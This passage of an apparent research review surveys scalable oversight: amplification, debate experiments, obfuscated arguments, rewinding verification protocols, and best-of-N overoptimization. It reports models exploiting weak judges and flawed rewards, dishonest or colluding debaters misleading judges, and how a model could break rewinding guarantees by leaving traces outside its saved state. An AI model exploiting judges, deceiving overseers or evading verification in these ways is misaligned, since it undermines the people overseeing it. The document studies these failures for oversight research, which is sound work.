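| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All problems | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In mathematics and computer science, the recursive version solved less than a third as many problems as the plain model when it had no hints about how to split them. With hints, it did better than the plain model in every subject. Some of the gain in logic and chess probably comes from being able to run code rather than from splitting. But the large drops in mathematics and computer science are good evidence that finding the right split is a separate skill, which a capable model can lack on problems it could otherwise solve.

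None of these systems kept each model's input within Christiano's range. On the counting test, Qwen3-Coder sometimes sent out one line at a time. A ten-word line carries only about 33 bits at Shannon's lowest estimate, but the design lets a model send much longer pieces. Zhang and colleagues say safeguards for such systems remain largely unexplored.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a design that hides more from the model. When the model calls itself on a subquestion, it starts a new frame containing only that subquestion, and it predicts each next word from the current frame alone. Only the answer goes back to the frame above. The design passes messages the way HCH does, but its questions and answers can still be any length.

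### Why organisations of capable people fail

Large organisations divide thinking among people who each see part of a problem, and many such organisations do badly at tasks a single competent person could manage. If HCH is an enormous bureaucracy, it might fail for the same reasons.

Christiano and colleagues gave three reasons why copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people. The copies have no careers or rivalries, since training rewards them only for solving the current problem. They can work one after another, so a task doesn't have to suit many people working at once. Their collaboration can also be useful even if it is extremely inefficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the next model can learn from their answers and the process can repeat. At that rate, ability would double in eight rounds if distillation lost nothing. Organisations of people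 also often outperform individuals, despite their problems.

Critics of HCH reply that selfishness is not the main reason bureaucracies fail, since most people in them mean well. They think organisations lack good places to divide a problem, where the people on each side need to know little about the other side. Software companies have this problem constantly. Even when a manager explains a whole project in detail, without splitting it, the programmers may build something that doesn't do what the customer wanted. Copies with identical values could misunderstand each other in the same way.

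The critics also doubt that a person can delegate the job of judging expertise. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a confident impostor might ask an adviser to choose between them, but then faces the same problem in choosing the adviser. Adding layers of advisers doesn't help, because the person at the top still has to decide whom to believe.

Defenders of HCH answer that a careful person could spend more than 99% of the group's effort on preventing such failures. That person could send the top-level question to many independent teams without splitting it, have other teams criticise the results, and let every worker look back at the original question when an instruction is unclear. The extra checking would add work to each round of training, but distillation would keep the total from growing exponentially.

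These measures help only if someone thinks of the right checks. If nobody asks an important question, the group's answer may still look complete to everyone. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* proposes giving workers a record of the whole tree of questions, so that they can search it for failures that no single worker could see. But the record would be far too long for one person to examine, so the workers would have to split it into pieces. Ought points out that a group that can't yet solve complex problems in pieces may be unable to examine its own work that way either.

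The reply from Christiano and colleagues deals well with rivalry and waste, but not with the shortage of good ways to split a task. Their argument requires collaboration to help at least a little, and on the mathematics problems above, unaided splitting made the results much worse. A person coordinating the models might have noticed this and directed them to another split, as the hints did. Nobody has shown that people can do this reliably on problems they couldn't solve themselves.

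### Which tasks split well

Splitting a task works best when each worker needs only a short description of the current situation. In the Towers of Hanoi, 39 bits are enough for any move, even the last of a million. It also helps if someone already knows the procedure, and if each step has one right answer, so that workers can catch mistakes by voting. Searching records, counting and labelling entries, and carrying out long calculations fit these conditions fairly well.

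In tasks like the film reviews, the meaning is spread across a text or depends on what the text leaves out. Dividing such a task more finely may make it harder, since each worker is less likely to notice that something is missing. Tasks that need a new idea may split easily once someone has had the idea, but the relay players and the unaided models often got stuck before that point.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate amplification with the task of comparing two designs for a transit system. They suggest splitting the comparison into the designs' usefulness, cost and possible risks, and then splitting each of these again. Workers could estimate maintenance costs from similar projects a few figures at a time. It is harder to judge from fragments whether a timetable would suit the people who live along a route. The plan also includes "search for any risks", but no list of subquestions guarantees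 that the workers will think of the risk that matters.

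## Can a few small checks settle a large question?

In amplification, someone has to find a good way to split the question before the work can begin, and then every subquestion in the tree has to be answered. Debate uses the same kind of tree but takes less work. Two AI systems argue for different answers, each looking for the point where the other's case fails, and a weaker judge checks only that point. The debaters split the task, so the judge doesn't have to, and a debater who notices that something is missing has a reason to mention it.

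In 2018, Christiano gave an example of how overseers with tiny inputs could tell what a picture shows. Two debaters can see the picture, but the judge can't. One says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears. When the other disagrees, the first supports this with a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, and the judge looks at that pixel.

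Christiano had played three rounds of this game, inspired by Geoffrey Irving's work on debate, and thought an honest debater could win quite easily. He concluded that a group of low-bandwidth overseers could probably classify images too, by following the claims in the opposite direction, from pixels to lines to ears to a cat. That is a much bigger job, because the group has to look at every pixel that matters and combine the results, whereas a debate ends at one pixel.

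*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a version of debate built for people, using photographs of cats and dogs. Each debater may draw rectangles for the judge and reveal one pixel in the whole game. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, replies that the green is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob needs another explanation. The debaters seldom have to use their pixels. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so leaving it hidden amounts to agreeing with her. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in informal games, but they left formal tests for later.

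The pixel carries little information, but the judge also reads all of the debaters' statements. A few ordinary sentences exceed Christiano's upper limit of about 100 bits, and they come from systems competing to win. This kind of debate therefore reduces how much a judge has to verify, but does not give the protection against attacks that small inputs are meant to provide.

### A judge who sees six pixels

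Irving and colleagues also ran an experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The judge saw only pixels and the two digits under dispute. It was a neural network trained to name a digit from a few bright pixels chosen at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing bright pixels, and the judge then chose the digit that looked more likely. The players could not lie about a pixel, but they could pick misleading ones. In the main version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and the honest player succeeded on an image only if it beat all nine false digits. In a harder version, the liar did not name a digit in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

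| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, lie left open | Debate, lie fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| Four | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Fixing the lie helps because the honest player then has to rule out only one digit. For example, a pixel in the lower curve of a 3 may be enough to show that it isn't a 7. The lies that still worked mostly claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and the easiest were passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. An 8 has nearly all the strokes of a 5, and since the players could reveal only bright pixels, the honest player could not show a dark spot where an 8 would have ink.

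The inputs were about the size Christiano had in mind. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so six bright pixels and their positions carry at most about 96 bits, and four carry at most about 66. The liar still fooled the judge on 11% of images when the judge saw six pixels and the lie was fixed, and on about 26% when the lie was not fixed. The judge was a small neural network, which is much easier to fool than a careful person, but the experiment shows that fewer than 100 bits can mislead a judge if an opponent chooses some of them.

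The experiment also did not test whether training produces honest debaters. Irving and colleagues assigned the roles, and the players chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge. The results show how well an honest player does when both players are strong, which is what the theory of debate is about.

### Stories hidden from the judge

Later experiments used text. In the most common design, the debaters had read a short story, and the judge had to answer a question about it with little or no access to the story. The debaters could quote from it, so quotes served the same purpose as revealed pixels. Researchers usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, often the wrong one, and the judge can ask questions.

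In the first experiments, reported in 2022, judges could look at the story briefly, and short debates did not make them more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, judges did better with debate than with consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists the reasons Michael's group gave for the difference from the 2022 results. The 2023 judges could not read the story at all, could question the debaters, and decided for themselves when to stop. Many mistakes under consultancy happened because the adviser withheld the relevant evidence, which is much harder to do with an opponent present.

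In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges, and that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But the advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage. That same year, Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when no information was hidden from the judge.

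Part of the benefit therefore came from finding the right quotes. That is a problem for anyone who hopes debate will help people judge arguments they can't follow. It matters less for low-bandwidth oversight, because the overseer isn't allowed to read the story either and needs this sort of help. However, the quotes and speeches in these experiments were far longer than such an overseer could read.

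### Newer experiments

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judges who could see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

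In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, since a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to add.

More surprisingly, a single criticism gave the judge nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect. In theory, debate gets most of its power from long exchanges, so these experiments barely test that power. The tasks may also have been too easy to need long exchanges, because a judge can often directly check an objection such as "this program fails on an empty list".

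The results with human judges are weaker than they first look. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific or technological developments. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Each then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but did not improve after consultancy.

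Guessing would give 50%, so the judges ended up less than eight points above chance. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges being correct, which could fairly easily happen by luck. The experiment is decent evidence that debate corrects some false beliefs, but not that people judge reliably after reading a debate. A weighted vote among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related fact that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

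Debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Voting and discussion among AI judges didn't reliably help either. In groups of similar models, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answers more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. Irving and colleagues based their hopes for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and these discussions suggest that this isn't always true.

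Debate is meant mainly as a training method, so the most important evidence is how models behave after many debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and the first replies before a model judges the exchange. Carro and colleagues describe this work as the first evidence that debate training makes models less likely to exploit flaws in their reward than ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings does. They also mention an experiment in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge too.

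### What 51.7% means

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates how well debate would work as the gap between overseer and system grows. It gives each model separate Elo ratings as a judge and as a debater, and compares both with the model's general ability. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. This is encouraging because it suggests that improving the judge helps more than improving the debaters hurts.

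The study's estimated success rate at a gap of 400 Elo points is 51.7% for debate. The rates for the other three games are much lower, at 13.5% for finding the culprit in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% for stopping an AI system from escaping in a war game.

The 51.7% figure is the estimated chance of success for a whole chain of oversight, not of a single debate. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. If the chain had three equally difficult steps, each would need about an 80% chance of success to give that figure. The estimate also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. The encouraging pattern was also absent on one set of yes-or-no questions, where the ratings of both judges and debaters stayed mostly flat as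 general ability rose.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

The theory of debate explains why people expect more than these results show. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. They never discuss beaches, temperatures or Hawaii. If Alice had a better objection to Bali, she would have used it, so from one exchange between two strong debaters the judge learns something about all the exchanges they could have had.

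Counting primes is a more exact example. There are 172 primes below 1,024, but suppose Alice claims 173. Bob asks her for separate counts of the primes below 512 and the rest. The true counts are 97 and 75, so she has to get at least one wrong to reach 173. If she says 97 and 76, Bob picks the upper half and asks her to divide it again. After ten divisions, only one number is left, such as 1,003, which Alice has to call prime. The judge finds that 1,003 is 17 times 59, so Alice loses.

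The judge has done some addition and tested one number, while a direct count would have required testing about a thousand. Each further division doubles the range a debate can cover, so 200 divisions would be enough for all numbers up to about 60 digits long. Alice does best by telling the truth from the start, because Bob then has no false count to attack.

Irving and colleagues state the general result in the language of computational complexity. Let H be a judge that can run any reasonably fast procedure. If H answers alone, it can solve problems in the class P. If one AI system may supply evidence for H to check, this extends to NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. With two debaters who take turns, the answer to a question q is yes if

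∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice can open with a statement that lets her answer whatever Bob replies, and she can keep answering him until the judge rules for her. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can solve everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The single criticism that helped Elasky and colleagues' judges covers only the first two steps of the formula.

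Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of the debate the judge has to read. Suppose a circuit computes the answer, where a circuit is a network of gates that each carry out one simple logical operation. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her list or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then Alice's value for that gate and for its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes

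log₂(s) + 3 bits.

A circuit with about a million gates therefore takes 23 bits, fewer than the lower of Christiano's two numbers. With his upper number of bits, the circuit could have about 8 × 10²⁸ gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for any problem a debate of reasonable length can settle, the number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If these conditions held in practice, this would be the best argument that a low-bandwidth overseer can supervise very large tasks, because the judge would never read enough to encounter an elaborate argument.

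But the conditions are demanding. The debaters in this model can compute anything, so Bob always finds the mistake if there is one. One of them has to argue for the truth. Everyone also has to agree in advance on how the circuit is built, but nobody can write down a circuit that determines whether a timetable suits the people along a bus route.

Finding a single flaw also settles a question only if the argument depends on every step. In the film reviews that Ought used, two paragraphs of indirect evidence could support a claim that no single quote did. Refuting one piece of that evidence barely weakens the case. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated that confidence. They also say that people may find such debates hard to judge.

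Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with people at OpenAI, described another gap to Filan, the host of AXRP, in 2021. A model may know that a rule of thumb works because it worked throughout the training data. No short series of steps leads from that rule to something a judge can check, and nobody can go through all the data in every debate. This resembles the knowledge that Dai's translator can't explain. Debate helps with long arguments that people can break into parts, so it probably recovers little of what overseers lose when they can't use intuition.

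### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano found a more basic problem in 2020, while running debates about physics. The debaters knew a fair amount of physics, the judges were online workers who knew little, and the questions were simple but had counterintuitive answers. Dishonest debaters could build long, complicated arguments, known as obfuscated arguments, that their opponents knew to be wrong but couldn't refute briefly.

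Suppose N is a 600-digit number, the product of two 300-digit primes that neither debater knows. Alice claims that N is prime. Bob has run a quick test that shows it isn't, but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice argues that N has no factor between 2 and its square root, and divides that range in half. Bob should now pick the half that contains the smaller factor, but he can only guess. Narrowing the range to a single number takes about 1,000 halvings, and his chance of guessing correctly every time is about one in 10³⁰⁰. He almost certainly ends up at a number that isn't a factor. The judge checks that number, finds that Alice was right about it, and rules for her.

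Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so questioning her would not help. Only one part of her argument is wrong, and nobody can tell which. In this example, Bob could still win by running his test in front of the judge. But in a dispute about physics or policy, his reason for doubting Alice may be an intuition that he can't turn into a short argument.

If the judge sided with Bob whenever an argument was too long to check, a dishonest Bob could defeat any true claim whose proof is long by insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere. Irving and colleagues had hoped to deal with hard questions by rewarding debaters who admit ignorance and can justify it. That works only if the judge can tell when a question really is too hard, which an obfuscated argument makes difficult.

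Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a solution in 2025. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, so he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then has to choose a claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim alone.

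In the example of the 600-digit number, suppose Alice divides the range into a million parts. Bob gives each part a one-in-a-million chance of containing a factor, which fits his belief that exactly one of them does. Alice has no better idea than Bob of where the factor is, so she can't show that any of his estimates is wrong.

The main condition is stability: a true claim must have an argument whose conclusion still holds when the estimates are slightly wrong. Suppose that N really is prime and Bob still gives the same estimates. Each is now wrong by one in a million, which is too little for any judge to detect, so Alice would lose even though she is right. To win, she needs a different argument, with fewer steps or steps that each matter less. When such an argument exists, an honest debater needs only about as much computing power as the opponent. It isn't known how many of the questions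 people care about have stable arguments, and there may well be few where a conclusion rests on a long chain of exact steps.

### Rewinding a single system

Every form of debate so far needs one debater to argue for the truth. Developers may not be able to count on this. They want oversight because they don't know which systems to trust, and two copies of an untrustworthy model might both be dishonest.

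Recent theoretical work treats human judgement as an oracle, which can be asked questions but not inspected. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) defines this oracle as a function that takes a question and returns 0 or 1, and looks for protocols that use it as rarely as possible. A large task then becomes a computation that includes human judgements at various points. Each of these points is an oracle gate, which follows no fixed rule, so a judge can check it only by asking the person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' circuits had only logical gates, which a judge can check against a fixed rule.

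Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient proof system of this kind can work for every computation that consults an oracle. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains that researchers had avoided this limit by assuming an honest opponent or by considering only robust computations. A computation is robust if its result stays the same when a small share of the judgements are wrong. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi relied on robustness to remove the need for a second debater, but the verifier had to do much more work than in a debate.

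*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by rewinding the AI system, which can't be done with a person. Developers can save the system's exact state, ask it a question, then restore that state and ask another question, and the system won't remember the first one. Barnes had told Filan about a similar idea for debates. A judge could question a saved copy of a debater from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what has happened since and so can't adjust its story.

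One of Guan and colleagues' examples is a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company has broken. Checking the report directly would take an expert a long time. Their protocol works roughly as follows:

1. The model fixes a complete list of the human judgements that its answer depends on, together with a record of the calculation that leads from them to the answer.
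2. The verifier, which can be an ordinary program, saves the model's state.
3. The verifier checks that the calculation follows from the list. The model encodes its record so that a false one fails at many places, and reading a few of them is enough.
4. The verifier picks some of the judgements at random and asks the model what it had listed for each, restoring the saved state between questions.
5. A person makes the same judgements. The verifier accepts the answer only if they all match.

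Rewinding prevents the model from making up entries as it goes along. If the model remembered earlier questions, it could fit each new answer to what the verifier had already seen. After a rewind, its answer to a question about entry 503 can't depend on whether the verifier has asked about entry 17.

Robustness makes the small sample sufficient. Suppose the answer stays the same unless more than a fraction ε of the judgements are wrong. To support a false answer with a valid calculation, the model must then have listed more than that fraction incorrectly. The chance that t random checks all miss the errors is at most

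(1 − ε)ᵗ.

For ε = 0.1, 44 checks miss them just under 1% of the time. The number of checks needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε and doesn't depend on the size of the task, so 44 are enough for a thousand judgements or a billion. The table shows the number needed for two levels of certainty.

| ε | Checks for a 1% chance of missing the errors | Checks for a chance of one in two trillion |
|---|---|---|
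| 0.3 | 13 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 270 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 2,828 |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 28,405 |

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a judge like the six-pixel network in the 2018 digit experiment. The computation ran this judge on many random sets of six pixels from the same image and checked whether most of the sets favoured a particular digit. The largest version used 2²⁶ sets, or about 67 million.

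The verifier consulted the judge about as often for large computations as for small ones. The median was 76 times for the smallest version, with 256 sets of pixels, and 80 for the largest, where the verifier used about 840,000 times fewer judgements than the full computation. The chance of accepting a false answer was below one in a trillion. So few checks were enough because these circuits were very robust, with ε around 0.3.

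This fits low-bandwidth oversight better than a debate in ordinary language. Each question to the judge consists of six pixels and a digit, about 100 bits in total. A person acting as judge would make 76 separate small judgements without reading any arguments from an opponent. Guan and colleagues' main theorem also requires every question to the oracle to be short.

### What the rewinding protocol requires

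The digit experiment shows that the protocol runs as intended, but not that it is useful for this task. Guan and colleagues point out that a verifier could estimate a majority by sampling about 76 sets of pixels without involving the model. The protocol is needed only when the computation does more with the judgements, for example by using earlier answers to choose later questions. Guan and colleagues also selected images with a fairly clear majority, so the experiment provides little evidence about how common robust computations are.

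For most tasks, the verifier must first read the whole computation once and store a summary of it. Developers can reuse the summary when they run the same computation on many inputs, but someone must first write the task as a fixed computation, which brings back the problem of finding a good split. The model must also produce a proof, which in the largest tests took about 60 times as long as running the computation directly. The gap would be smaller if each judgement took a long time.

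The model must also have no memory outside the saved state. If it can write to a file, send a message or leave a trace on another machine, it can pass on to its later runs which questions the verifier has asked, and the guarantee no longer holds. A developer can meet this condition for a model that runs alone on a machine the developer controls, but doing so is much harder for an agent that browses the internet or works with other agents.

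A further difficulty is that the theory assumes the oracle always answers correctly, whereas people make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for these mistakes. In its example, an organiser tests an AI system's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by checking a few randomly chosen requirements. Each extra check makes the organiser more likely to find a conflict, but also more likely to reject a correct schedule by mistake.

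The same is true of the rewinding protocol, since it rejects an answer after a single mismatch. If a person makes each judgement correctly 99% of the time, a true answer passes 44 checks only 64% of the time, and 76 checks only 47% of the time. Tolerating a few mismatches would help. For ε = 0.1, a verifier who makes 105 checks and allows up to four mismatches has less than a 1% chance of either kind of error, if the person's mistakes are independent. This would also allow for an honest model that can't predict every human judgement exactly. It would not help if the person always made the same mistake about a certain kind of question, because the wrong judgement would count as the correct one.

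The most serious limitation is the assumption of robustness. It is reasonable when an answer depends on many judgements of similar weight, such as whether most of a company's customers are satisfied. But one email can be enough to show that a company broke the law. If the model reports that the company did nothing wrong, a single false entry on its list may hide the only evidence. With a million records, ε is then less than one in a million, and 44 random checks have about one chance in 23,000 of including the email. To be sure of finding it, the verifier would have to check every record.

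## Searching for solutions the overseer could not think of

A debate can show which of two answers is better, but someone has to come up with the answers first. The puzzle about rearranged cubes, for example, became easy to split only after someone thought of sorting the digits. Christiano suggests that a group of limited overseers can replace this kind of insight with a search. The group generates very many candidate ideas, perhaps by sampling from what a person might propose, and evaluates them until it finds one that works.

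### Insight by trial and error

Solving the cube puzzle requires a quick way to tell whether two numbers contain the same digits. Workers who can't see how to do this could list simple operations and try each one on a few numbers. Reversing the digits doesn't help, because 41,063,625 and 56,623,104 contain the same digits but are still different when reversed. Adding up the digits gives 27 for both, but it also gives 27 for 999. Sorting the digits gives 01234566 for both and 999 for 999, so the workers can find that sorting passes these tests without seeing in advance why it would work.

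However, the workers needed a test. Someone had to realise that the puzzle depends on finding an operation whose results match if and only if the digits match, and that realisation is a large part of the insight. The group could also search for the test, but it would then need a way to judge tests.

In Christiano's words, the search reduces "find a good solution" to "securely evaluate whether a solution is good". This helps because a group can put far more work into judging a candidate than into producing it. He thinks the most interesting question for security is whether workers can judge in pieces small enough for low-bandwidth oversight. Judging may also involve searching, for example for a hidden purpose in a plan. He expects those searches to be easier than the original one, since the evaluators need only repeat the kind of thinking that went into hiding the purpose. If he is right,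 each search relies only on easier ones, so the argument isn't circular.

### Cost, coverage and lost guidance

The commenter who had described scientific work as having "wide" state objected that brute-force search is slow. If one idea in ten billion is good and a system judges a thousand ideas a second, finding a good one will take nearly four months on average. Christiano replied that nobody has to run the whole search. If each worker divides the candidates among 16 others, ten billion candidates fit into a tree nine levels deep, and after each round of training, distillation replaces the lower levels with a model. A bigger search therefore takes more rounds, and he expects the length of each round to depend mostly on how fast the model can learn.

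This reply shifts the burden to distillation. After enough rounds, the model has to pick out the best of ten billion ideas without looking at them one by one. It can learn to do so if good ideas have something in common, as good chess moves do. But if the task is to guess the combination of a lock, there is no pattern to learn, so distillation doesn't speed up the search.

The same commenter doubted that the group could cover every possible solution. The evaluators would need a way to divide the solutions among themselves, which is hard when a solution consists of continuous quantities such as lengths or temperatures. Christiano answered, "You can pick randomly." If a fraction g of the candidates are good, the chance that N random draws miss all of them is about e⁻ᵍᴺ, so 4.6/g draws find one 99% of the time.

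Random draws solve the coordination problem, but g still depends on where the candidates come from. At Shannon's lowest estimate, a particular English sentence of 100 characters carries 60 bits, so even a perfect imitator of English would produce it only about once in 10¹⁸ draws. Most ideas can be worded in many ways, which makes them easier to find, but an idea that needs several sentences would come up far less often. The search is practical only if whoever proposes the candidates already has a good sense of where to look.

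The commenter also thought that random search would miss a chance to make the process safer, because a guided search builds solutions gradually and can abandon dangerous ones before they are complete. Christiano agreed that his version leaves all of this work to the evaluator.

### How often the search finds an attack

How good the evaluator has to be depends on how rare good solutions are. Suppose that a fraction g of the candidates are good and a fraction a are attacks, which would make an ordinary overseer stop cooperating. The evaluator accepts a good candidate with probability p and an attack with probability q, and rejects everything else. If the search stops at the first candidate that the evaluator accepts, the probability that this candidate is an attack is

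aq / (aq + gp).

The table assumes that the evaluator accepts every good candidate (p = 1) and that one candidate in a billion is an attack (a = 10⁻⁹), although nobody knows the real value of a.

| Share of candidates that are good (g) | Share of attacks accepted (q) | Chance that the result is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 9% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 91% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 | 9% |
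| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0001 | 0.1% |

When one candidate in a million is good, an evaluator with no resistance to attacks is still fairly safe, because the search nearly always finds a good solution before it finds an attack. When only one in ten billion is good, the search comes across ten attacks, on average, for every good solution. To bring the risk back down to 0.1%, the evaluator must accept no more than about one attack in 10,000. In general, keeping the risk at r requires

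q = p × (g/a) × r/(1 − r).

The search is therefore most dangerous where it would be most useful, on problems whose solutions nobody would think of. Being more suspicious of every solution doesn't help, because safety depends only on the ratio of q to p. An evaluator who rejects nine out of ten attacks and nine out of ten good solutions is no safer than one who accepts everything, and the search takes ten times as long.

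Even with repeated checks, the evaluator needs small inputs, because copies of the same person don't fail independently on an attack. If the checks were independent, and each let through every good solution but only one attack in ten, four checks would let through one attack in 10,000.

Nearly all of the candidates are ordinary bad ideas. Accepting one does less harm than accepting an attack, but accepting even a tiny fraction of them can make the search useless. If the evaluator mistakenly accepts one bad idea in a million, and only one candidate in ten billion is good, it will accept about 10,000 bad ideas for every good one.

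The formula also shows how much guidance can help. If a guided search makes attacks a thousand times rarer, the evaluator can accept a thousand times the share of attacks at the same risk. But guidance can also make attacks more common if the search learns to produce whatever the evaluator accepts and the evaluator tends to accept attacks.

### What happens when a search chases a score

Developers often score every candidate and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N sampling. This is riskier than stopping at the first acceptable candidate. If attacks score higher than any honest solution, the search will choose an attack whenever it has generated one. If one in a billion candidates is an attack, the search will choose an attack 0.1% of the time after a million candidates and 63% of the time after a billion, even if it found an acceptable solution early on.

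Researchers have measured a milder version of this problem, in which the winning candidates are merely worse than their scores suggest. The classic experiments are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large model's ratings stood in for what people really want, and smaller models, called reward models, learned to predict those ratings from 90,000 comparisons. The researchers then generated many replies to each prompt and kept the one that a small model scored highest. As the number of replies n grew, the true rating of the winner first rose and then fell. It followed

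R = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d² measures how far the chosen replies depart from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The rating peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. d grows slowly with n, so the decline is gradual. If the peak came at about 1,100 replies, the gain would not disappear until about 70 billion. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from searches of up to 1,000 replies, and it still held at 60,000.

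Newer work explains why the curve turns. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied questions with definite right answers. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With few candidates, this depends mostly on which kind of answer scores better on average. With many, it depends on which kind has more extreme scores. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, and the wrong answers have a lower mean but a wider spread, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

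n\* = exp[(μ꜀ − μ𝓌)² / 2(σ𝓌 − σ꜀)²],

where μ꜀ and σ꜀ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct answers, and μ𝓌 and σ𝓌 are those of wrong ones.

Small differences in spread greatly change how many candidates it takes for wrong answers to catch up. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Wrong answers catch up at about 270,000 candidates if their standard deviation is 1.2, about 260 if it is 1.3, and only seven if it is 1.5. A developer who tested the scorer on a few hundred candidates could easily miss the problem at 1.2.

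Yano and colleagues then used several highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so the conditions for a reversal seem to be common. They also devised a rule for stopping the search early, which sorts the scores into a high group and a low group and assumes that the high group contains the correct answers. The rule improved accuracy where long searches were reducing it. It would fail if wrong answers scored higher on average, as they would in a successful attack.

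More human judgements make a scorer more reliable, but the improvement is very slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is a limit on the strength of the search, measured in the same way as d² above. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and chose the best of up to 8,192 replies. For the smallest scorer, this curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain. A plain logarithm accounted for 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but a straight line managed only 57.1%. Doubling √log M means raising M to the fourth power, which would take a developer from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion.

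The result also suggests how long a search should be. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log M. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A search through ten billion candidates would then need billions of human judgements.

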